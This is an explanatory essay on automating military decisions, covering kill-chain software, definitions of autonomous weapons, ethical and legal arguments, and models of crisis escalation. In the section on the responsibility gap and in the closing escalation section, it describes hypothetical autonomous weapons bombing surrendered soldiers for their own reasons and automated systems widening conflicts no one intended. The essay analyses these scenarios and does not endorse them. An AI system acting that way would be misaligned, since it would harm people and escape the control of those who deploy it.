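# Limits on automating military and security decisions: human control, opaque models and escalation at machine speed

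## How military decisions are divided between people and machines

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance images, warn of attacks, defend computer networks, recommend targets and steer weapons. Some of this software only advises people, while some acts without human approval. Governments, officers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about which decisions people should still make, whether a person can judge a complex model's output in the seconds or minutes available, and whether automated forces reacting to each other could widen a crisis that neither side wanted.

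Militaries were handing parts of their decisions to machines long before modern AI. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) traces this practice from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated release points for bombardiers, to the guidance kits of the late 1990s, which only needed an operator to enter coordinates. With the target-recognition software now in development, the operator defines a set of targets and an area, and the weapon searches that area for them.

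### One strike, step by step

US forces describe a strike as six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which soldiers call the kill chain. The wording dates from 1996, when Gen. Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's Chief of Staff, predicted that American forces would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial summary of doctrine, links the six steps to dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up too late for staff to plan the strike in advance.

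To find a target such as a mobile rocket launcher under trees, a force gathers drone video, satellite images and radio signals, usually far more than its analysts can examine. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* (Schogol, 2026) that his command had been "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts. Software now does much of the initial sorting and flags what a person should look at.

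Fixing the launcher means establishing where and what it is. Forces do this with software that *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, calls vision AI. The software detects objects on a screen, follows them and labels them "vehicle", "building" or "person". It can label an object correctly only if its digital library contains that kind of object. During tracking, the software keeps the label attached while the launcher moves.

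The decision to strike is made in the step that doctrine calls "target". Staff must satisfy themselves that the launcher is a lawful target (the rule of distinction), that the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and that they have taken feasible precautions. Then they choose a weapon, and someone with authority approves its use. Software is now used in this step too. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts targeting information on a digital map, and *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US combatant command uses it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of internal documents, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that makes it possible to use more AI in designating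 targets.

The role of software during an engagement varies with the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, reports that a typical small-drone strike in Ukraine involves three to six people, including a pilot for each drone and a commander who decides whether to strike. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, so navigation assistance and automatic target recognition have become routine in Ukraine. A drone that can finish its attack without the link is harder to stop by jamming, but nobody can call it off in the last seconds.

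To assess the strike, analysts again use software to help compare images from before and after, then decide whether to attack a second time. A mistake here affects the start of the chain, because nobody will look for a launcher wrongly recorded as destroyed or correct whatever caused a civilian death that the analysts missed.

The commander who approves the strike therefore works from material software has already filtered. The commander sees the launcher on the screen but not the objects the software did not flag, and may have no independent view of the scene.

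### A network intrusion and a missile warning

The same chain describes other military work, though machines and people split it differently. In network defence, monitoring software detects intrusions by comparing traffic and log-ins with known attacks or normal behaviour, then groups related alerts and scores them. Many defensive products block an address or cut an infected computer off from the network within seconds, before telling an analyst. People usually make the slower decisions about who was behind the intrusion and whether to strike back at a machine outside their own network.

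In missile warning, almost all the automation is in detection and tracking. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and software estimates the missile's path and likely area of impact. Ground radars may confirm the track minutes later. Duty officers then judge whether the signal is real, and political leaders decide how to respond. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so each minute the officers spend checking leaves the leaders one minute less to decide.

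### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI usually sort systems by the human's role in the decision. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves each action. The US uses Maven this way. It can present a target to a commander, but people order the strike. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while that person supervises and can stop it. For example, the Phalanx gun on US warships has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and the crew can order it to hold fire. People are *out of the loop* if nobody takes part once the system has started. For example, crews launch Israel's Harpy munition towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar's emissions and then dives on the source.

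The labels describe who triggers an action, which can be a poor guide to who exercises judgment. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, illustrates this with an invented scene. An Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence cell that the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the case. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice. The commander is in the loop by any definition, yet can check almost nothing. Journalists have described something similar in Gaza, where Israeli personnel reportedly approved recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military has rejected the journalists' figures as baseless.

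A weapon that operates on its own may leave less to chance than one that needs a person to approve each strike. Phalanx fires only at fast objects closing on the ship, at short range and mostly over open sea, and the captain decides in advance when it may do so. A person who sets those limits carefully has arguably exercised more judgment than someone who approves forty strikes in an hour. This reasoning has limits, because a weapon such as Harpy can be restricted to attacking radars and still be unable to detect what is next to them.

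Kahn objects to the phrase "human in the loop" for the related reason that it gives a false sense of security, because people tend to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias). Kahn also points out that keeping a person's hands on the controls can make things worse. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the F/A-18's computer sets the angle of climb, and under the Navy's flight manual the pilot should "attempt to remain out of the loop" while monitoring closely. The pilot stays responsible throughout. The example is persuasive evidence that control and responsibility can be separated, but a catapult launch repeats the same physics every time, unlike the hunt for a hidden launcher.

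### Where advice ends and a weapon begins

A *decision-support system* is software that identifies threats or recommends targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, described the difference to Schogol as AI supporting the kill chain versus AI controlling it.

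The leading official definition, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), depends on what it means to "select" a target. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the individual target or a "specific target group". The software in such a weapon may still find and identify potential targets, prioritise them, time the shot and guide the munition to its target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A homing munition running the same code could therefore be semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after the tank column on the northern road, and autonomous if the order is to hit any tank of that model within ten kilometres.

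This definition has prompted several disputes. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* contrasts it with one that the UK Ministry of Defence used in 2011, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction", a test almost no system would have met. The American definition is broader, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes that it includes ordinary systems that armed forces have operated for decades. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's 2023 revision removed the word "human" before "operator", but the directive still defines an operator as a person, so the change has little effect.

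The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a United Nations group of government experts, defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person set the parameters of the target, so the definition includes weapons like Harpy.

CSIS wants to go further and treat targeting software itself as a weapon. It argues that the decision to kill increasingly happens in the program that fuses the sensor feeds and assigns the drones, while regulators still focus on the drone. There is a good case for this. In a sworn declaration that Schogol cites, the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated that US forces had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes. The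 figure does not show how long anyone considered each target, since many teams work in parallel, but it suggests how much can depend on software that the directive does not treat as a weapon. The wider definition could blur the line between a tool that proposes targets and one that fires on them, unless regulators keep the test of whether a person still selects the targets.

Even specialists have trouble applying the terms. The CSIS paper states in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, although Russia's V2U has come closest. Elsewhere it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The wording may soon change again, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive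 within 90 days.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

These definitions cover both old and new technology, which can hide an important difference between them. In older air-defence systems such as Phalanx, engineers wrote the conditions for firing themselves, based on features such as an object's speed, heading and distance. Such rules can be wrong, and a harmless object can satisfy them, but an investigator can find out which conditions it met.

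Deep learning replaces the written conditions with training. Engineers run a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, on many labelled images while an algorithm changes the numbers until the network's answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for "launcher" or can simply read one off the numbers afterwards. Training lets the software recognise things that no engineer could specify by hand. It also ties performance to the training data, so a network that does well on desert footage may fail in snow or against new camouflage. Retraining can change the network's behaviour in ways that earlier tests never covered. The Cove reports that lawyers are debating whether each such update to a decision-support system requires a new legal review.

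### Two standards for the human role

Many states and campaigners want *meaningful human control*, a standard that requires people to have enough understanding, time and power to answer for a use of force. In September 2025, 42 states endorsed it in a joint statement. Some who share its aim criticize the phrase. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" too vague and too contentious, and proposes "mindful" control to stress deliberate, conscious judgment.

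The Pentagon's directive requires *appropriate levels of human judgment* over the use of force, but a person does not have to approve each engagement. A commander may exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. A weapon that cannot finish within those limits must break off or request further input. Lawfare explains that the directive does not ban any type of weapon but determines which ones need an extra review. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls that campaigners suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the policy prohibited them.

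The word "appropriate" in the American standard is no more precise than "meaningful", but the two standards differ in practice. Meaningful human control starts with the person, who must really have been able to understand and stop the attack, whereas the American standard starts with the weapon's design and lets the right amount of human involvement depend on the circumstances. The Cove treats these and the similar British and NATO formulas as closely related standards that rest on the same law of war but imply different procedures, training and record-keeping. The UN draft combines language from both in "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it would secure partly through limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. It remains a draft. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports from Geneva that a conference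 in November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations.

### The evidence available

Neither standard can settle how well people perform the role it gives them. That is partly a factual question, and each kind of evidence on it has different weaknesses. Theoretical argument can show how a danger might arise, but not how often. Past accidents and false alarms involved real weapons and pressure, though investigators tend to study the failures and seldom the thousands of uneventful days. In experiments, researchers can vary a machine's advice and measure how people respond, but the participants are usually volunteers who know that nobody will die. The same is true of crisis games. Tests of explanation methods can establish whether an account of a model's output is accurate, but not whether an officer could use it in thirty seconds.

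Reports from current wars are the most direct evidence of these decisions, but they rely on anonymous sources and on governments with reasons to withhold information. Laws and directives record what states were willing to write down, but a crew on duty at night may act differently.

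## The arguments for reserving decisions to people and for automating them

Both standards for the human role assume that a person adds something to a decision to use force that software would not. Philosophers, lawyers and roboticists disagree about what a person adds and whether it is worth the delay and human error that come with it.

Only some of the arguments for reserving decisions to people depend on how well machines perform. *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) summarises a report in which the International Committee of the Red Cross separates objections based on the limits of technology from those that would remain whatever the technology could do. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, makes the same division in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017),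 asking first "can they do it?" and then "should they do it?" Evidence from trials and combat could in principle settle the first question but cannot settle the second, and better machines would strengthen some of the objections behind the second.

### Whether machines can apply the law of war

The legal objection starts from the rules of distinction and proportionality, which require an understanding of what people are doing and why. Objectors say that a machine only matches patterns, so a person has to make these judgments. Human Rights Watch concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards". Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) quote this claim in *Out of the Loop* and dispute it.

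In one of the fullest replies to critics of autonomous weapons, Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argued that they compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended (Heller, 2023). Decades of psychological research have found that bias, emotion and exhaustion impair real soldiers' judgment, most of all in danger. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025), which answers critics, adds that much of the law depends on things a sensor can detect. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even without any intention of fighting, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until they raise their hands or show a white flag.

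Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only where it can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. Heller thinks such weapons may pass that test in the near future in the air and at sea, but may take decades to pass it in close fighting in dense cities, or may never do so.

This reply works better for distinction than for proportionality. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of targeting software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. If the object is a possible rocket launcher under trees, someone first has to settle that launchers of that kind are lawful targets. Software can then help decide whether the object is a launcher, and where it is. But proportionality weighs what a campaign would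 gain from destroying the launcher against the lives of people nearby, and no camera can record that gain. A commander can make the comparison before launch, but it holds only while the scene stays the same. If a family walks up to the launcher after the weapon has left, a person or a machine has to make the comparison again. Even on distinction, Heller concedes that some cases need human judgment, such as that of two boys playing with toy guns.

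Two of Heller's critics, Schwarz and Renic (2025), reject the comparison between soldiers and machines. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, they argue that states wrote the law for flawed human beings who know what a violent death is, and that scoring both on one scale treats war as an engineering problem. They also doubt that the machines will perform well, because developers train and test them on limited and sometimes unsuitable data. Heller answers that armies can't rehearse their soldiers for every situation either, or expose them in training to a realistic fear of death. Both sides have a point, but neither has the figures to settle the dispute. Marta Bo, another participant in the exchange, notes the lack of statistics on human targeting errors, without which nobody can say how accurate a machine would have to be to outperform a soldier.

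Better technology could therefore defeat the legal objection. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners that if they oppose these weapons for being unable to tell civilians from combatants, their objection will no longer apply once the weapons can.

### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, uses the same comparison to argue for automation. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he starts from the premise that soldiers regularly break the laws of war, often out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. Engineers can build machines without these emotions. Arkin concludes that armies should try to build a machine that obeys the law better than soldiers do, even if imperfectly, because it would spare civilians.

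Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents. 60% of marines and 45% of soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

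Arkin then explains how a robot might do better. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It can combine readings from more sensors than a person could take in before firing. It need not distort new information to fit an existing belief, as people tend to do under stress. A robot alongside soldiers could also record and report their crimes, and its presence alone might deter some of those crimes.

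This case has several weak points. The survey documents human failings but contains nothing about machines. Much of the abuse it covers, such as kicking a civilian or wrecking a house, is unlike the decisions that most autonomous weapons would take over. The advantage of being able to hold fire comes from moving the soldier out of danger, and a remotely piloted drone already does that while leaving the decision to a person.

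Arkin lists reasons why armed forces kill civilians, including genocide, collective punishment and the belief that it will help to win the war, and considers such thinking alien to AI. But some of the people who would give autonomous weapons their targets do think this way. A soldier ordered to fire into a crowd can refuse, whereas a machine with the crowd on its target list would fire unless its designers had built in a refusal that the commander could not switch off.

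Arkin acknowledges large unsolved problems, including how to put the law into a form that a machine can use and how to tell fighters from civilians. In a later article, Arkin limits the proposal to specialised missions with "bounded morality", meaning that a machine has to meet moral standards only in the situations its designers planned for. The examples include clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. Clearing rooms is the kind of close-quarters work in which Heller expects machines to trail soldiers longest, so two leading advocates of these weapons seem to disagree about where to use them first.

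### The responsibility gap

Even a machine that outperformed soldiers would make mistakes, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asks in *Killer Robots* who could fairly be blamed for them. He argues that an army fights justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, combatants owe their enemies at least that much respect, and courts could not prosecute war crimes if nobody were responsible. He also argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, and concludes that using such a weapon is wrong.

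Most of the article defends the second premise. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so knowingly and for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control what it went on to do.
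- The commander sent the weapon into battle but did not choose the target.
- The machine cannot take the blame, because punishment must make an offender suffer, and Sparrow doubts that a machine ever could in the relevant sense.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them but are too young to bear full responsibility.

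Defenders of automation reply that an officer who uses a weapon knowing it may go wrong accepts the risk. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, so officers can answer for autonomous weapons in the same way, they argue, and there is no gap in responsibility. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that existed in 2007 but expects it to fail as autonomy grows, because the harm may then come from a weapon hitting a target it chose itself rather than missing one the officer chose.

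The dispute then depends on how much the officer could have foreseen. Sparrow imagines an aircraft with beliefs and motives, possibly including revenge, which no weapon now in service has. The artillery comparison fits well if an officer sends a munition with a known error rate to hunt radars over empty desert for twenty minutes, but badly if the weapon's software has changed since anyone tested it or if the weapon is searching a town. Engineers can narrow the gap by making weapons more predictable and widen it by making them more adaptable, so this objection belongs partly to each of the Red Cross's two groups.

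Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This is less unfair to the officer, who volunteered. It does less for bereaved families, who in Sparrow's view are entitled to know the reasons for a death as well as who is responsible, because the volunteer may be unable to give those reasons.

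Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that the state remains responsible through the commander who authorised the deployment. That could support a claim against a government even where no individual was at fault. The UN draft text rules out transferring responsibility to machines, a provision that Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomes. With such a rule, a court knows where to look for the responsible person, but the rule does not make it fair to punish an officer who took every reasonable precaution.

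Keeping a person in the loop does not close the gap either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose AI-run display marks another aircraft as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but has no time to check the AI's judgment, much like the Australian commander in The Cove's scene who has ninety seconds to approve a strike.

### The dignity argument

Many people would object to letting a weapon decide whom to kill, even if it were accurate and an officer had agreed to answer for it. They argue that whoever makes this decision owes the victim recognition as a human being with one life to lose, and that only someone who understands life and death can give it. Because a machine lacks that understanding, they argue, it treats the victim as an object, even if the target is lawful.

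The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes versions of this view from the philosopher Peter Asaro, Human Rights Watch and Heyns. Heyns recognises that soldiers' compliance with the law is "appallingly low" and accepts that autonomous weapons might one day save many lives by outperforming people, but would still refuse them full autonomy over killing.

One reply is that soldiers have long killed people without recognising them as individuals. Heller gives the example of reconnaissance by fire, in which troops shoot into a place where enemies may be hiding, without knowing who is there. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it is morally different for a combatant to be killed by a machine than by a soldier. They ask whether the same worries apply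 to long-distance weapons that people guide.

Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier firing blind still understands what it means to kill. This distinguishes the soldier from the machine, but it may not matter to the person hiding in the building. People also program and deploy the machine. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose fully autonomous weapons, but they find it unclear how, on this argument, a soldier's decision differs from the decisions of those people.

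Heller's main objection is that a ban based on dignity could lead to more civilian deaths, because it would apply even if the weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. A civilian whom an exhausted gunner shoots by mistake also has dignity.

Some who favour a ban have conceded part of this. Sparrow's later article, *Robots and Respect: Assessing the case against Autonomous Weapon Systems*, grants that the idea that these weapons are "evil in themselves" has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but argues that the foundations are strong enough to justify prohibition. A reply, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), rejects even this weaker claim and calls the line between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* notes that supporters of a ban have yet to agree on a feature that all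 autonomous weapons share, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity.

These replies narrow the dignity argument more than they refute it. The argument is most persuasive against a weapon that searches for people who match a profile, and has little force against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Heyns discusses only force against human beings, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) likewise recommends extending the UN draft's prohibitions to autonomous systems that target people. Greater accuracy would not answer the argument for those who accept its premises.

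### Slowness and reluctance as restraints

Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument on what they describe as an uncontested feature of the law of war, which permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. A soldier can therefore decline, as George Orwell did in the Spanish Civil War when a half-dressed enemy ran along a trench holding up his trousers. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its instructions. If such weapons replaced soldiers, no one could have a last-minute change of heart, and armies might come to use all the force the law allows against every lawful target. They conclude that a person should be able to intervene during an attack, even if the machine complies with the law better than people do.

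They accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh this argument, whereas Heyns does not think that saving lives would settle the matter. They also accept that engineers might build machines that hold back as people sometimes do, though they see few signs that states plan to build them. Even then, engineers would have to decide in advance when the machines should show mercy.

Heller doubts that such mercy makes war more humane, because sparing lawful targets has unintended consequences and soldiers who can feel pity can also feel hatred. The man whom Orwell spared, for example, was free to shoot someone the next day. How often soldiers hold back is also uncertain. Arkin cites a Second World War study by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Arkin uses the figure to show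 how hard it is to make people fight, but Shany and Shereshevsky could use it as evidence of restraint. Historians have since disputed how Marshall arrived at the figure.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) extends the two lawyers' argument to decision-support systems. It describes a *principle of restraint*, by which armed forces do not attack every lawful target, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they lack the capacity. Software that generates targets in bulk removes much of the limit on capacity, so destruction could grow enormously without any breach of the law.

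Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would find 18,250 a year. If an army that used to strike all 100 targets struck only a tenth of the longer list, it would still carry out about 18 times as many attacks. Greater accuracy would not prevent this increase, because every correct recommendation adds another lawful target.

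Shereshevsky presents this as theory, without data, and leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy less without such software. There is reason to doubt that it would, since air forces in the Second World War burned whole cities without targeting software, and an army that cannot find precise targets may bomb areas instead. The claim is more plausible for armies that strike only what is on their lists, because a longer list then means more strikes.

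A human approver does not guarantee restraint. Opinio Juris' *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023) argues that protection comes from a commitment to decency and a refusal to define targets too broadly, which people in the loop may lack. Officers who want to strike everything the law allows could approve targets almost as fast as the software supplies them.

New legal limits might replace the practical one. Shereshevsky suggests presuming a software-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. But states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might respond by moving more of its forces among civilians.

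### When there is no time for approval

If an attack arrives before a person can assess it, a defence that waits for approval will fail, and the people it protects may die. A machine can react in time, within limits that people set beforehand, so the defenders should let it fire without individual approval. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that the time available for such decisions, especially in air combat, would often become too short for a person.

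An anti-ship missile shows how little time there can be. It flies just above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close. The greatest distance at which the radar can detect it, in kilometres, is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The constant comes from the size of the Earth, with an allowance for the way the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. For a radar on a 20-metre mast and a missile at 5 metres, the square roots are about 4.47 and 2.24, which gives a distance of about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, covers that in about 90 seconds. One flying at 900 metres per second takes about 30.

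The crew has only part of this time to decide. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to confirm the track, and its interceptor flies at 600 metres per second and has to meet the missile at least 5 kilometres away. The interceptor takes about 8 seconds to fly that far. That leaves about 57 seconds for a decision against the slower missile and about 7 against the faster one. These figures are invented and assume a single missile that the radar detects at the first possible moment. The crew would have less time if several missiles came at once, or if it wanted to keep time for a second shot.

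A trained officer might manage a simple approval in 57 seconds. In 7 seconds, the officer could do little more than press a button when told to, which would add delay but little judgment, so the argument for automatic fire is very strong. As with Phalanx, the important human decision comes earlier, when the captain sets the limits.

The time limit also depends on where the defenders put their sensors. The same formula gives a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres a horizon of about 235 kilometres, which would increase the time available from 90 seconds to about 13 minutes if the radar could pick out the missile at that range. A navy can therefore sometimes gain time for human judgment instead of automating the decision.

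The argument is much weaker for attackers, who usually choose when to strike. When an officer planning a raid on a building is in a hurry, it is often because commanders have set a fast pace. Sparrow expects competition to blur this distinction, because once one state has weapons that work without human oversight, others will have a strong incentive to copy them. The worry about escalation starts here, since each side could then use the other's speed to justify its own.

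Leaders deciding whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack may have minutes to do so after officers have checked the warning, because an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight is 20 times as long as the slower anti-ship missile's approach and 60 times as long as the faster one's. They can wait longer if some of their forces, such as submarines at sea, would survive the attack and could respond afterwards, whereas a ship's crew has to stop an anti-ship missile before it hits.

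## How machine-speed responses could escalate a crisis in theory

### The fear of being struck first

Two governments that both want peace can still go to war if each fears that the other will strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling compared them to a householder and a burglar, both armed, who meet at night. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could build on each other even between rational opponents. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960.

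In a simple version of the problem, a government must either strike now or wait. Let F be its loss from a war that it starts, S its loss if the enemy strikes first, and p its estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike. Striking costs F whatever the enemy was planning. Waiting costs S if the attack comes and nothing if it does not, so the expected cost of waiting is p × S. The government therefore loses less by striking when

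p > F/S

If a side would lose 40 units in a war it started (F) and 100 units if it were struck first (S), it would strike once it put the chance of an attack above 40%. Schelling compares the loss from wrongly attacking (here F) with the loss from wrongly waiting (here S − F), which gives the same threshold. If S is no greater than F, striking first never reduces a side's expected loss, however likely an attack looks. When that holds for both sides, neither gains by striking first in a crisis, a condition strategists call *crisis stability*.

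The formula leaves out law, conscience and allies. It does separate what a government stands to lose from what it believes, and haste affects the belief. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government puts the chance of an attack at 5% just before an alarm sounds. Its sensors raise the alarm in 95% of real attacks, and also in 5% of cases where no attack is coming. After the alarm, the chance of an attack is

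(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50%

That 50% estimate is over the 40% threshold. With ten more minutes, staff could consult a second, independent sensor with the same error rates. If it detected nothing, the estimate would fall back to 5%, and if it confirmed the alarm, the estimate would rise to 95%. The second check would catch 19 out of 20 false alarms. Without those ten minutes, a government has to decide using the 50% estimate.

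Poor information can do the same damage even when there is time to calculate. If the sensors give false alarms in 20% of quiet cases, but staff believe the figure is 5%, they will still put the chance of a real attack at 50% when it is 20%. They would then start a war that they should have avoided under their own rule. This mistake would be easy to make with an AI warning system. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, because no large record of real nuclear attacks exists. Nobody could be sure of its error rate in a real crisis.

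Schelling found that fear of a surprise attack does not automatically compound. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking by accident or irrationally. If that chance is 20% on both sides, each still does better to hold back and knows that the other does too, so each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If the chance rises above 50% for either side, both attack, without a gradual spiral in between.

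A spiral appears once Schelling replaces perfect calculation with nervousness or with a warning system that makes mistakes. The system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. A frightened government tells its staff to act on less evidence, so they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Its opponent then faces a greater risk of accidental attack and starts acting on less evidence too. Each side's response can be measured as the increase in its own false-alarm risk divided by the other side's last increase. The adjustments die away if the product of the two responses is less than 1. For example, if each side raises its risk by half as much as the other just did, the product is a quarter.

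Both sides end up in more danger than if they had agreed to be less sensitive, but Schelling saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce because neither side could see the other's criteria. Software makes enforcement even harder, because a rival might count missile launchers from a satellite but could not see how much evidence a program is set to require.

### Action and reaction between automated systems

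In Schelling's account, governments decide to attack. If armed forces automate their responses, a crisis could instead produce *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conflict grows wider or more violent without either side intending it. This could happen even if no AI chose to start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes how a conflict could escalate because automated systems and hurried people react to each other without knowing all the facts.

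The researcher Heather Roff gives the example of two states whose autonomous systems patrol the same border, such as the one between India and Pakistan. Each government has allowed its patrols to escalate in self-defence and linked them to other forces. A patrol on one side malfunctions and fires, or its sensors mistake a sudden turn for an attack. The opposing patrol returns fire and warns the forces behind it, which move forward or open fire. The first side's sensors detect those movements, and its forces respond. Every system may have followed its instructions correctly after the initial error.

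In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe the same danger between swarms of drones deployed close together. Each swarm would have to react within a split second or risk destruction, so a glint of sunlight that looked like a rocket flame could trigger an attack. They argue that armed forces could not test such encounters, because a realistic test would need the enemy's software as well as their own.

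A simple calculation illustrates how fast such an exchange could grow. Suppose that each reply is k times as forceful as the last, that a reply takes t seconds, and that people step in after T seconds. By then there have been T/t replies, and the force in use has grown by a factor of

k^(T/t)

The figures below are invented, and T is 60 seconds throughout.

| Each reply as a multiple of the last (k) | Seconds per reply (t) | Force after 60 seconds, as a multiple of the first shot |
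|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | about 56,000 |
| 1.2 | 2 | about 240 |
| 1.2 | 10 | about 3 |
| 1.05 | 1 | about 19 |
| 0.9 | 1 | about 0.002 |

In the last row the exchange dies out, and faster replies would only end it sooner. Speed is dangerous when k, which engineers would call the gain, is above 1. In this example, reducing the growth at each step from 20% to 5% limits the escalation more than doubling the time each reply takes. No real force could multiply its fire 56,000 times, because it would run out of weapons first. The figure means that the exchange would use up all the forces linked to it before anyone intervened, so the number of linked forces matters a great deal.

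When governments write their rules of engagement, they decide how strongly their forces will respond to a provocation. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan then announced that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, a harsher rule than it applied to crewed aircraft. China replied that it would treat an attack on its drones as an act of war and "strike back". If both governments had written those statements into software, each step would have triggered a more violent one. But people still made the decisions, and no such exchange followed.

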